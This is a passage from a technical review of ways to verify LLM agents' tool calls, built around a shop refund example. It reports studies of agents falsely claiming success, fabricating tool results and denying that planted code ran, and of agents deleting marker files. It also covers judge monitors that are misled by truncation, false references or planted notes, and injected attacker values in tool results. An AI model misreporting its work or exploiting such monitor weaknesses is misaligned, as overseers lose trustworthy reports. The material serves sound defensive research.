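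The researchers tested this with a small Gemini model and simulated tools on two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The researchers also instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking, so a more careful agent would probably gain less.

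In a separate test on the customer task, the agent that retried without checking first duplicated actions in about 42% of runs. Checking first and retrying if necessary reduced this to about 28%, and checking without retrying reduced it to about 20%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check.

Checking a postcondition detects only errors that violate the conditions written in it. The checking agent scored 100% for success on the customer task at the highest fault level, even though a fifth of its runs repeated an action. The postcondition published for that task covers the account's status but not the number of welcome messages sent. The refund postcondition needs the condition "there is only one" for the same reason.

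The harness also has to preserve the "unknown" value. If an outcome is still unknown when the retries run out, the published algorithm marks it as a failure. A shop's agent might then tell a customer that a refund failed when the money is on its way. Saying that the refund is unconfirmed would be more accurate, and a person could then follow it up.

A postcondition built from the call's own arguments cannot detect that those arguments were wrong. For example, if the agent invented the identifier A-10482 and the payment went through, the check still returns true.

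### Catching invented results

To test the claim "I have refunded $59.00", the harness should check both its log of calls and the refund records. The refund may have failed after the logged call ran, and a refund in the records may be one that a colleague issued last week.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) documents a case of this problem. Agents worked in environments with planted code that left a marker file when it ran. In three final reports, agents denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The marker file was also unreliable evidence, because some agents deleted or overwrote it, and one wrote its own report to the same location without ever running the code. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) checks both the log and the final records for similar reasons,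 although its method relies partly on a model.

The harness sometimes contributes to the problem. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The harness in that study let a model write a call and a final answer in the same output, then accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no call was executed. A harness can prevent this by rejecting any final answer that comes with an unexecuted call.

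#### Execution receipts

An execution receipt is a record that the harness creates when a call runs. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes receipts that the harness signs with a secret key:

signature = HMAC(key, id | tool | hash(input) | hash(output) | time)

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The model never sees the key, so it cannot forge a receipt. The harness asks the model to label each factual claim in its answer with a supporting receipt. Code looks up the receipt and compares the claim with the recorded values. If the agent says it has refunded $59.00 but no receipt for `refund_order` exists, the harness can stop the message.

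The signature is most useful when the records leave the harness, for example when an auditor reviews them later. Inside the harness, an ordinary log that the agent can't write to would expose the same false claim.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted responses, a third of them free of hallucinations. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of misreported counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It also flagged 4% of the clean responses. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types of hallucination, which were equally common in the test, average 87%.

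Looking up a receipt is exact, so the missed calls probably come from the previous step, where the system works out which call a sentence refers to. Models supplied the requested labels in only about 85% to 92% of responses. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this step in training by giving the model no reward if its answer cites a tool call that never happened.

A valid receipt shows what the tool returned, which may be wrong. It also doesn't prevent the original mistake, because a refund of the invented A-10482 would produce a valid receipt too.

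#### Comparing the answer with the results

Code can also look for an answer's numbers in the tool outputs. Kaynar and colleagues built a checker that flags an answer if none of its main values appears in any output. It also recalculates totals, averages and counts, and the agent can revise its answer once. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% of runs to 13.4% when the final check used code alone, and to 10.8% when a model also checked whether the answer addressed the question.

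The checker did not help when a tool returned truncated data. Fabrication in those runs was 38.3% without the checker and 40.7% with it. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A total like that agrees with every row the agent received, so comparing it with the tool's output reveals no error.

A crude comparison of answers with tool outputs can block more correct answers than wrong ones. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool outputs. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers for this reason, but without the monitor the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. The monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values.

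A simpler measure is to make the agent declare whether its lookup worked. Sethi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to start each answer with a machine-readable status, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The share of answers with a fabricated value or a false excuse fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Every lookup in the test failed, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would declare a failure after a successful one.

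Sethi and colleagues also suggest that software around the tool could turn an "ok" result with no usable value into an explicit error. They did not test this, but their results for explicit errors suggest it would help.

If the harness can't read the relevant records, it can check the agent's wording for signs of a false claim of success. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in customer-service conversations with known outcomes. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of false claims of success, compared with 13% for the best model judge. But half of its flags were wrong, and it performed much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani recommends checking the records directly when the stakes are high.

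### Actions that can't be undone

Even if a check finds that $59 went to a stranger, the shop may not get the money back. Automatic rollback, which restores the earlier state after an error, doesn't solve this because, as Althoubi points out, a silent failure raises no error to trigger it. Rollback also works only on systems the shop controls, so it can't recall an email or a bank payment.

The shop can instead design its tools to do a dry run first, performing their checks and calculations without changing anything. This would catch a refund larger than the purchase price, but not a permitted refund of the wrong order.

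A preview can catch that mistake if it reaches someone who knows what the customer wants. The shop could split the refund tool in two. `prepare_refund` would return the product, order date, amount and card, along with a preview number, and the harness would show these details to the customer. `confirm_refund` would accept only the preview number, so the agent could not change the order or the amount after the customer had approved them. The program should repeat its checks when `confirm_refund` is called, because another refund may have gone through since the preview. Customers can reject a refund for a product they don't recognize, though they might not if it offers them money for someone else's order.

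Reversible tools leave time to correct mistakes after the call. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before releasing the money, or issue store credit that it can cancel until the customer spends it. Holding refunds makes honest customers wait, so the shop might hold only the larger ones. A hold also helps only if a person or program reviews the refund during that hour. The refund has already passed the database checks by then, so the review has to compare the order and the amount with what the customer wrote.

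## Checking argument values against evidence

Database checks don't show whether a refund is for the order the customer meant, so the harness also has to compare the call with the conversation. Ordinary code can search the conversation for an order number, but the harness usually needs a second model to work out which order "my last order" refers to, or how much to refund for a broken mug.

### Where a value can come from

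An argument's provenance is the origin of its value. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, describe a correct value v as the result of applying a transformation t to a source e:

v = t(e)

The source is a passage in the conversation, an earlier tool result or a field in the tool's schema. The transformation can be an exact copy, a change of format or an inference. The table applies this to refunds, supposing `refund_order` also has an optional `refund_to` argument.

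| Origin | Example | Value in the call |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | The customer writes "refund order A-10482" | `order_id="A-10482"` |
| An earlier tool result | `find_orders` lists A-10482 as the newest order | `order_id="A-10482"` |
| A schema default | The schema sets the default to "original card", and the customer doesn't mention a card | `refund_to="original card"` |
| A change of format | The customer writes "59 dollars" | `amount=59.00` |
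| An inference | One of two identical mugs in a $59 order arrived broken | `amount=29.50` |

The agent's original call fits none of these rows. A text search would correctly find no support for "A-10482", but it would also find none for 29.50, which may well be the right amount.

A harness could make the agent state where each argument value came from. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training data, has a model label every argument with its source, such as the starting data, an earlier user message, an earlier tool result or the model itself. If the source is a tool result, the label must also give the turn and the field, so that code could look up the value there.

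An agent's label for the source of an argument value proves little on its own, because an agent that invents an order number can also invent a source for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, classes an agent's own statements about its sources as the weakest kind of provenance record.

### ProvenanceGuard

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, developed a system called ProvenanceGuard that looks for the evidence itself. It ignores tools that only read data. Before any other call runs, it asks a language model up to three questions and blocks the call at the first failure:

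1. Does the tool suit the step that the agent is working on?
2. Do the arguments suit that step, and does evidence support each value?
3. Does the context support only one action?

The condition for the arguments is:

CanAddress(arguments, step) and, for every argument p with value v, there is evidence e such that DerivedFrom(p, v, e)

The evidence must be a fact in the user's request or an earlier tool result, but it doesn't have to contain the exact value. For example, a payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, but a payment of $300 fails if the user wrote "$30".

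Some arguments have no source because the agent is supposed to compose them. An email's recipient should come from the context, but its body can be new text. ProvenanceGuard therefore has a model read the tool's documentation and decide which arguments need evidence, since requiring evidence for all of them would block most emails. However, an email to the right customer would pass even if its body promised a refund of $590, so a shop needs another check for composed text.

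The question about other possible actions catches a different kind of mistake. The model that answers it isn't given the proposed call, so it can't simply justify the agent's choice. If a customer's newest order is still in transit and an older one arrived yesterday, "my last order" could mean either. ProvenanceGuard should then block the refund so that the agent asks which order the customer means. The original refund call would fail an earlier check, because no evidence supports its order number.

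She and her colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 models on records of agents' runs from Agent-SafetyBench and WorkBench. The Agent-SafetyBench runs mostly involved requests that lacked necessary information, while the WorkBench runs involved office tasks with known correct actions. The researchers compared the system with a judge that only decided whether the call matched the user's intent, and with a single prompt that asked all the provenance questions at once.

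| Average result | Ordinary judge | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Faulty runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |
| Cost per case (four models) | $0.003 | $0.006 | $0.011 |

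The 2.1% figure mainly reflects how well ProvenanceGuard detects incomplete requests. WorkBench contains a broader mix of wrong tools and wrong values, so its 18.7% average is a better guide to how well the system checks arguments. But results varied widely between models. ProvenanceGuard missed 0.3% of faulty WorkBench runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 51% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

With GPT-5, ProvenanceGuard missed more faulty WorkBench runs than the ordinary judge (7.4% compared with 2.3%), but it interrupted far fewer successful runs (13.2% compared with 45.2%). For a strong model, the main benefit may therefore be fewer interruptions. The Agent-SafetyBench figures for correct runs are less certain because they come from only 34 runs.

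ProvenanceGuard also accepts the agent's plan for the current step without checking it. If the agent has wrongly decided to refund the customer's oldest order, a call that refunds that order fits the plan. The tests may understate or overstate this problem because neither benchmark recorded the agents' plans, so GPT-5 had to reconstruct them from the context and the proposed call.

### CAST's stricter rule

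*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang et al., 2026) used a much stricter rule to label training data for judges that review an agent's actions. A value counts as hallucinated unless it appears word for word in an allowed source. The labelling model must not accept inferences, common sense or "typical defaults", and must label a value as hallucinated if unsure.

The table shows what each written rule implies for a refund. In the last row, A-10391 is an older order that `find_orders` also returned.

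| Proposed value | CAST's rule | ProvenanceGuard's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A-10482, with no lookup | Reject | Reject |
| $29.50 for one of two mugs | Reject | Accept |
| "original card", from the schema | Unclear | No support in the permitted evidence |
| A-10391, for "my last order" | Accept | Reject, if the agent's plan is to refund the last order |

CAST's rule rejects a reasonable calculation but accepts the wrong order, A-10391, because that ID appears word for word in a tool result. ProvenanceGuard's rule handles both cases better, but it relies on a model to determine what follows from the evidence, and that model can accept a bad inference.

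Neither rule handles default values well. CAST's instructions list tool descriptions as an allowed source, but then require rejecting any value that doesn't come from a user message or tool output. ProvenanceGuard's formal condition doesn't include the schema as evidence for a value, although the model may apply it less strictly.

A shop could choose the rule separately for each argument. An order number should always be an exact copy, so the strict rule suits `order_id`, as long as another check confirms that it is the right order. The amount may need arithmetic, so the shop should allow a derived value for it.

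Saeidi and colleagues did not measure the strict rule's accuracy separately, but their results show that an overcautious judge can make an agent perform much worse. They compared their two trained judges with GPT-4.1 prompted to do the same job. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about two-thirds of valid actions, while the trained judges wrongly flagged 15% to 18%. Adding GPT-4.1 as a judge lowered a Qwen3-32B agent's average success rate from 31.7% to 22.8%.

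The trained judges left the success rate almost unchanged, at 30.4% and 31.8%, but made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks it completed in all four attempts rose from 11.5% to 19.5% with the larger judge and to 15.9% with the smaller one. Training on strict labels evidently did not make these judges reject most valid actions.

### The derivation gap

Judges can also reject a correct value because of how they receive the evidence. Ma and colleagues tested seven judges that score one argument at a time. Two of them, CLM and Jev, are scoring models that return a probability without writing text. The other five are general language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and their score is the probability they assign to "Yes" when asked whether the value is correct.

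The researchers used three benchmarks. FC-RewardBench supplied 630 single requests, each with a correct call and a wrong one from a real model. ComplexFuncBench has tasks, such as travel bookings, that involve several steps and long tool results. Its wrong calls also come from real models. FinTrace contains financial queries, and the researchers created its wrong calls by changing one argument at a time.

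On the two multi-step benchmarks, the judges received only recent steps and the first 1,000 characters of each tool result, so a correct value could be in the full history but missing from what they received. Developers often shorten an agent's history in a similar way to save space.

To compare judges fairly, the researchers gave each one the cut-off score at which it accepted 80% of all correct values. They then calculated the derivation gap for each origin p:

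gap(p) = acceptance of correct values in view − acceptance of correct values from p

A value is in view if its text appears in the part of the conversation given to the judge. On FC-RewardBench, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 86.6% of correct values in view but only 50.5% of correct defaults.

| Judge | ComplexFuncBench, all values out of view | FinTrace, all values out of view | FC-RewardBench, defaults |
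|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 30.8 | 26.0 | 31.9 |
| Jev | 22.7 | 27.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.7 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 24.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.0 | 29.8 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.0 | 23.3 | 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.1 | 30.7 | 50.5 |

The judges' gaps ranged from 22.67 to 36.13 points on ComplexFuncBench and FinTrace, and from 14.40 to 50.51 points for correct defaults on FC-RewardBench. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps.

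The judges may have had good reason for part of the gap on FinTrace, where only 45% of the values with no matching text were correct, compared with 97.5% of those in view. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap for defaults, which were correct about as often as values in view (77% and 75%).

Truncating tool results caused much of the gap on ComplexFuncBench. In one car-rental task, the correct vehicle number appeared 2,946 characters into a search result, well past the cutoff, and all four judges shown in the example rejected it. When the researchers gave three judges the full history, the gap narrowed by 38 to 63 points for values that had been cut off. Similarly, if a shop's `find_orders` tool returns a long list, a judge could reject a correct refund because the order was cut from the list.

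FC-RewardBench requests had no earlier tool results to cut, and the judges could read each default in the schema. One request asked about all of a person's internships without naming an organisation, so the correct organisation value was the default, "Not specified". All four judges in the main experiments scored this value below their cut-offs. Repeating the default and pointing out that the request contained no related words didn't change their decisions. They accepted the value once the input explained why the default applied.

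### Preferring a wrong value in view

A judge that can't see the evidence for the right value should be unsure. To test this, Ma and colleagues took 257 requests from FC-RewardBench and moved the correct value from each request to the result of an added lookup. Each result listed eight entries, and the request identified the right one by a detail unique to it.

Each request came in two versions with the entries in different orders. The correct entry was second in one version and last in the other, where the 1,000-character limit cut it off. A wrong entry came first in both, so the judges could always see it.

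The researchers measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50, and 100 is perfect. The four judges' AUROC ranged from 92 to 100 when the correct entry was visible and from 40 to 49, worse than guessing, when it was hidden.

The judges did worst when they could see the wrong value, scoring 27 to 40. When three of them received the full history, their scores rose to 98 to 100. So if the shop's lookup lists old orders first and the harness cuts off the end, a judge may prefer an old order to the right one. Listing the newest order first would help with this request, but not with a request about an older purchase.

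#### Evidence chosen to fit the answer

A harness could instead shorten the history by searching it for the proposed value and showing the judge the surrounding text. But this search can only return passages that contain that value. If the agent wrongly proposes A-10391, the harness will show the judge a genuine record of A-10391, which may not mention the newer order.

Ma and colleagues tested such snippets on 59 wrong values from ComplexFuncBench that appeared in the full history but not in the judge's view. Each snippet included up to 150 characters on either side of the value. The snippets raised all four judges' average scores for these values by 14 to 39 points out of 100. With the snippets, CLM, Jev and Qwen3-8B accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 values at a cut-off of 0.5, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two.

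The larger judge was evidently better at detecting values that appear in a record but don't answer the request. A shop with a smaller judge should also give it the other orders for comparison.

### DeRef: working out the value first

Ma and colleagues propose DeRef, in which a separate model, the deriver, works out the expected value of each argument before the judge scores the agent's proposed value. The deriver receives the full history and the schema but not the proposed value. For each argument, it writes up to three sentences that give the expected value and its source, or state that the context doesn't determine one. The harness adds this text to the judge's usual input as a reference.

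For the original refund call, the deriver should write that the context doesn't determine the order number, which gives the judge a reason to reject "A-10482". If the agent had called `find_orders`, the deriver should name the newest order and quote its entry, so that the judge could see that A-10391 doesn't match.

The researchers used Qwen3.8-27B as the deriver for every judge. The table shows each judge's AUROC without and with the reference.

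| Judge | FC-RewardBench | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 72.5 → 89.6 | 63.4 → 85.6 | 83.4 → 89.1 |
| Jev | 90.8 → 93.3 | 75.0 → 88.7 | 89.1 → 93.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8 → 89.5 | 66.8 → 83.1 | 85.2 → 92.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.0 → 93.4 | 78.9 → 95.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 |

All twelve scores rose, and all four judges reached at least 98 on the test with the hidden entry. The strongest rival method was RevisEval, which shows the judge a revised version of the agent's call. DeRef beat it by a statistically significant margin in eight of the twelve comparisons and never did significantly worse.

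Reading more text explains only part of the improvement. On ComplexFuncBench, giving Qwen3.8-27B the full history raised its score from 78.9 to 85.5, and also letting it reason at length raised the score to 90.3. It scored 95.1 with a shortened history and a reference it had written itself. Working out the answer before seeing the agent's proposal seems to help a model judge that proposal.

DeRef reduced the derivation gap but didn't remove it. On ComplexFuncBench, the gap for values cut from what the judges saw fell from 57–75 points to 26–38. On FinTrace, the gap for values with no matching text barely changed.

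#### Extra cost

Generating a reference for one argument took an average of 2.4 seconds on FC-RewardBench and 7.3 seconds on ComplexFuncBench, using one high-end processor. The judges took between 0.008 and 0.12 seconds. The refund has two arguments, so it would need two references, which the shop could generate at the same time.

A delay of a few seconds is probably acceptable before a refund but not before every product search. It is also no longer than the delay when a model reads the full history and reasons before judging. Qwen3.8-27B took 11.2 seconds per argument this way on ComplexFuncBench and was less accurate than with DeRef.

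#### When the deriver is wrong

Judges also follow references that are wrong. Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in references with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

In one case, the user asked for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon". The altered reference gave the time as 15:00 and still quoted the user's words. All four judges accepted 15:00 and rejected 17:00, although they could read the original request. An attacker could exploit this by hiding an instruction in a tool result to mislead the deriver.

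Hiding the agent's proposal from the deriver makes some of these errors less likely. On ComplexFuncBench, it reduced how often the deriver gave the agent's wrong value as the expected one from 6.6% of cases to 1.1%. On FC-RewardBench, the rate fell from 10.9% to 8.2%. Hiding the proposal can't prevent two models from making the same mistake independently. If the agent and the deriver both take "my last order" to mean the newest order, the judge will approve the refund even if the customer meant the one delivered yesterday.

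The study didn't test frontier models as judges. Related evidence suggests that a wrong reference could still mislead a stronger judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, tools to inspect an agent's finished work. They added a false note saying an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

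In most of the Claude models' reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. That experiment used whole tasks and a note with an expert's authority, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to DeRef. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, less confident wording had a weaker effect. Developers could try labelling the reference as another model's estimate, though neither study tested this.

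Ma and colleagues recommend storing each reference with the judge's score, so a reviewer can see why the judge accepted a value. They also advise sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge.

### What support in the text can establish

A value can have clear support and still be wrong. The customer may mistype an order number and happen to enter the number of another of their orders, or the shop's database may list the wrong price. In both cases the agent can copy the value exactly, and a provenance check will trace it to a real source.

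An argument value may also come from a source that should not be allowed to set it. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) placed false details, such as an attacker's account number, in material that agents read during ordinary tasks. Without a defence, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B used the attacker's value in 93% of cases. The researchers' defence checks whether the text supports the value and whether the text's source is allowed to set that argument. It reduced the rate to 9%, but also lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 90% to 83%.

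An agent issuing a refund may take the destination card from the payment record, but not from a note in a product review. A shop can write such rules in advance for its most important arguments. They won't help if an authorised record is wrong.

A correct value can also lack support. The invented "A-10482" might happen to be the customer's last order, or the evidence for it might have been in a message that the harness removed to save space. The shop therefore shouldn't deny the refund just because a value lacks support. The harness should block the call and tell the agent to look up the order or ask the customer. If `find_orders` then lists A-10482 as the newest order, the agent can repeat the call with evidence for both arguments.

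## Measuring a model's confidence in a tool call

An evidence check such as DeRef needs a second model and can take several seconds per argument. The model that wrote the call already produces signals that take less computation to get, such as the probability it gave to each token of the order number. An estimator turns these signals into a confidence score. The score should be calibrated and should also discriminate between correct and wrong calls, since it can have either property without the other.

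### Calibration error and AUROC

Calibration error measures how far confidence scores are from actual success rates. For the usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), a developer takes past calls with known outcomes and sorts them into bins by score. The developer then compares the average score in each bin with the share of calls that were correct:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

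Here n_b is the number of calls in bin b, and N is the total number of calls. Suppose the shop has 100 past refund calls. Of these, 60 were scored at 0.9, but only 48 of them (80%) were correct. The other 40 were scored at 0.5, and 20 of them (50%) were correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Some researchers use a smoothed version that replaces the bins with a continuous curve, so the result doesn't depend on the bin boundaries.

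AUROC measures discrimination. If every correct call is paired with every wrong one, it is the share of pairs in which the correct call has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two correct calls score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong calls score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct call scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC figures for judges in the previous section are multiplied by 100.

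*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why calibration isn't enough. If 70% of an agent's calls are correct and a program scores every call at 0.7, the calibration error is zero. But the AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are the same, so the shop can't use them to decide which refunds to check.

A score that ranks calls well but is poorly calibrated is easier to repair than one that ranks them badly. If every correct call scored 0.2 and every wrong one 0.1, the AUROC would be a perfect 1.0, even though 0.2 understates how reliable the correct calls are. A developer could recalibrate the scores by replacing each one with the success rate of past calls that had similar scores. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* that a correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC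 unchanged. Such a correction therefore can't fix a score that ranks calls badly.

### Scores from token probabilities

Suppose the model writes the order number as three tokens, `A-`, `104` and `82`, and gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. Researchers usually convert each probability p to a negative log-likelihood, −ln p, which is close to zero for a near-certain token and grows as the probability falls. Here the values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.51, which an estimator can combine in several ways.

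| Estimator | Negative log-likelihood | Converted back to a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.54 | 0.58 (the product of the three) |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.83 (their geometric mean) |
| Maximum | 0.51 | 0.60 (the lowest of the three) |

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model would write exactly this order number if it sampled from its predictions. It falls as a call gets longer, even if no single token is doubtful. For example, 40 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a product of 0.67.

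Averaging corrects for length but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If the model gives 39 tokens a probability of 1 and the remaining token 0.60, the geometric mean is 0.99, while the product and the minimum are both 0.60. Jain and colleagues chose the minimum for a similar reason when they used token probabilities to trigger a documentation search.

All three scores are almost free, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway.

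### Sampling the call again

An agent that has no basis for an order number might write a different one each time. Semantic entropy measures this kind of variation. The harness asks the model for the same call several times, at a setting that lets the output vary, and groups the calls that mean the same thing. It then calculates:

H = −Σ_k p_k × ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of samples in group k. The standard version weights each sample by its probability instead of counting all samples equally. If all ten samples refund A-10482, the entropy is 0. It is 0.67 if six refund A-10482 and four refund A-10391, and 2.30 if every sample has a different order number.

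The method needs a rule for deciding which calls mean the same thing. For ordinary text, researchers often use a language model to check whether two answers imply each other. Ye and colleagues tried this for tool calls on one model, and it did worse than grouping only identical text, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.75. They also tried parsing each call and comparing its contents, which treats `refund_order(order_id="A-10482", amount=59.00)` as equal to the same call with its arguments in reverse order.

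### Asking the model

A harness can also show the model its own call and ask whether the call is correct. In the version Ye and colleagues tested, the prompt contains the request, the tool definitions, the proposed call and ten sampled alternatives. The model answers A for true or B for false, and the confidence score is the probability it gives to A. Two worked examples, one with a correct call and one with an incorrect call, show the model the format.

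An even simpler method is stated confidence, in which the harness asks the model for a number, such as 85 out of 100, and uses it as the score. This works with any model that can write text, but the results are uneven. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) tested stated confidence on five unnamed models, including two sizes of a closed commercial model. For two of the open models, it had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 on a set of single calls, which is barely better than chance. The same two models reached 0.74 to 0.77 on multi-step tasks.

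Part of the problem seems to be having the model write its confidence as a number. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same material twice, measuring its confidence once by the number it wrote and once by the probability it assigned to the answer "yes". Using the probability raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets and by 0.02 on the other. The written number evidently left out some of the model's information about its own uncertainty.

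### How the estimators compare

Ye and colleagues compared all of these estimators except stated confidence on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used set of requests with known correct calls. They tested eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters.

The 1,000 main requests fall into four groups, based on whether the model is also given tools it doesn't need and whether the request takes one call or several. The researchers scored the model's most likely answer and drew ten more samples to calculate semantic entropy. They left out the 3.4% of answers that a program couldn't parse, since those calls could not have run.

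The evaluation also used 240 requests that the supplied tool could not satisfy. It included only those for which the model wrote a call anyway, and all of these calls were wrong. The table shows each estimator's AUROC, averaged over the eight models.

| Estimator | One tool, one call | All four groups combined | Combined, plus unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
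| Average over tokens | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy (identical text) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Asking whether the call is true | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens in the call | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The simple sum did best in all three columns. But its AUROC of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen wrong call still gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen correct one about a quarter of the time. Declining the calls with the lowest scores can therefore improve accuracy, but the score is far from able to identify every wrong call.

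The combined results are more useful to a shop than those for any one group, because the shop will probably use a single cut-off for all its calls. An estimator can rank calls well within each group but do worse on the combined set if one group's scores are higher for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The average over tokens scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on the separate groups but only 0.71 when Ye and colleagues combined them.

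The sum's lead over semantic entropy is less certain than it appears in the table. Grouping calls by their parsed contents raised semantic entropy's score to 0.74 on the combined groups. The sum still had the higher median on all ten mixtures of requests that the researchers tried, but the difference was statistically significant only on the two that included unanswerable requests. With 30 samples, or with more variation among ten, semantic entropy roughly matched the sum on the answerable requests, but it needed ten to thirty extra generations to do so.

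### Why sampling adds little

Semantic entropy works well for questions in ordinary language, where a model can phrase an answer in many ways and often spreads probability over several answers. Tool calls vary less because the schema determines most of the text. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 for tool calls and 0.71 for answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 distinct groups for tool calls and 6.4 for the factual questions.

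For example, when a user asked for the value of a sculpture by Rodin, Qwen2.5-7B added `year=1882` to the call, although the schema defined only the sculpture's name and the artist. The model gave `year` a lower probability than most of the other tokens, so the sum reflected some uncertainty. But all ten samples contained the same mistake and differed only in whether they used single or double quotation marks, so the entropy was zero once the harness grouped them by meaning.

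The problem is worse for models that rarely vary their answers. Zhao and colleagues sampled each call five times and used agreement among the samples as the confidence score. For the two closed commercial models, 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical, and the AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.62. It reached 0.76 to 0.81 for an open model family whose samples varied more. A team can therefore check whether sampling is worth trying by repeating a few dozen calls and counting how many change.

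### Counting only the meaningful tokens

The product has a different weakness because it includes the probabilities of tokens that don't affect what the call does. Suppose the model can put single or double quotation marks around the order number and gives double ones a probability of 0.8. The product for the order number then falls from 0.58 to 0.47, although both versions would refund the same order.

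Ye and colleagues wrote rules that keep only the tokens at which the model makes a real choice: whether to make a call, which tool and arguments to use, what value to give each argument, and how many calls and arguments to include. The rules drop most punctuation and any part of a tool's name that the earlier part determines. In the shop, `refund` would count because the model could have written `cancel`, but the `_order` that follows would not. The rules depend only on the format of the call, so applying them doesn't require the correct answer.

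This raised the sum's average AUROC on the combined groups from 0.76 to 0.78, but the change was inconsistent across models and not statistically significant. Calibration improved more clearly. On the smoothed measure, calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091 for the sum and from 0.075 to 0.053 for the maximum. The full product tends to be underconfident because it multiplies many probabilities slightly below one, and dropping the irrelevant ones brings it closer to the true success rate.

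The average over token probabilities had the worst calibration and was usually overconfident, since a typical token has a probability of 0.97 but fewer than 90% of the calls were correct. The score from the answer to "is this call true?" is harder to correct, because stretching or shifting the scale doesn't help when some lower scores belong to more reliable calls. Calls with a score of about 0.2 were right roughly 75% of the time, calls at 0.5 about 63%, and calls at 0.8 about 90%.

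### Reading the model's layers with MICE

The estimators so far use only what comes out of the model's last layer. Subramani and colleagues wanted to know whether the earlier layers hold more information. Their method, called model-internal confidence estimation (MICE), works as follows:

1. The model writes its call as usual.
2. At each earlier layer, the software takes the hidden states and applies the calculation that normally turns the last layer's states into tokens. This gives a draft of the whole call from every layer.
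3. A separate language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call.
4. A classifier combines the similarities with the product of the call's token probabilities, leaving out formatting tokens, and produces a score between 0 and 1.

The drafts from early layers are gibberish. For a question about rain in Sydney over the next five days, layer 25 of a 32-layer Llama model produced fragments that included "weather" and "Sydney". Layer 31 produced most of the right arguments, and the final layer produced a complete call to `forecast_weather`. The researchers expected that a call would be more trustworthy if it took shape gradually than if it changed sharply at the end.

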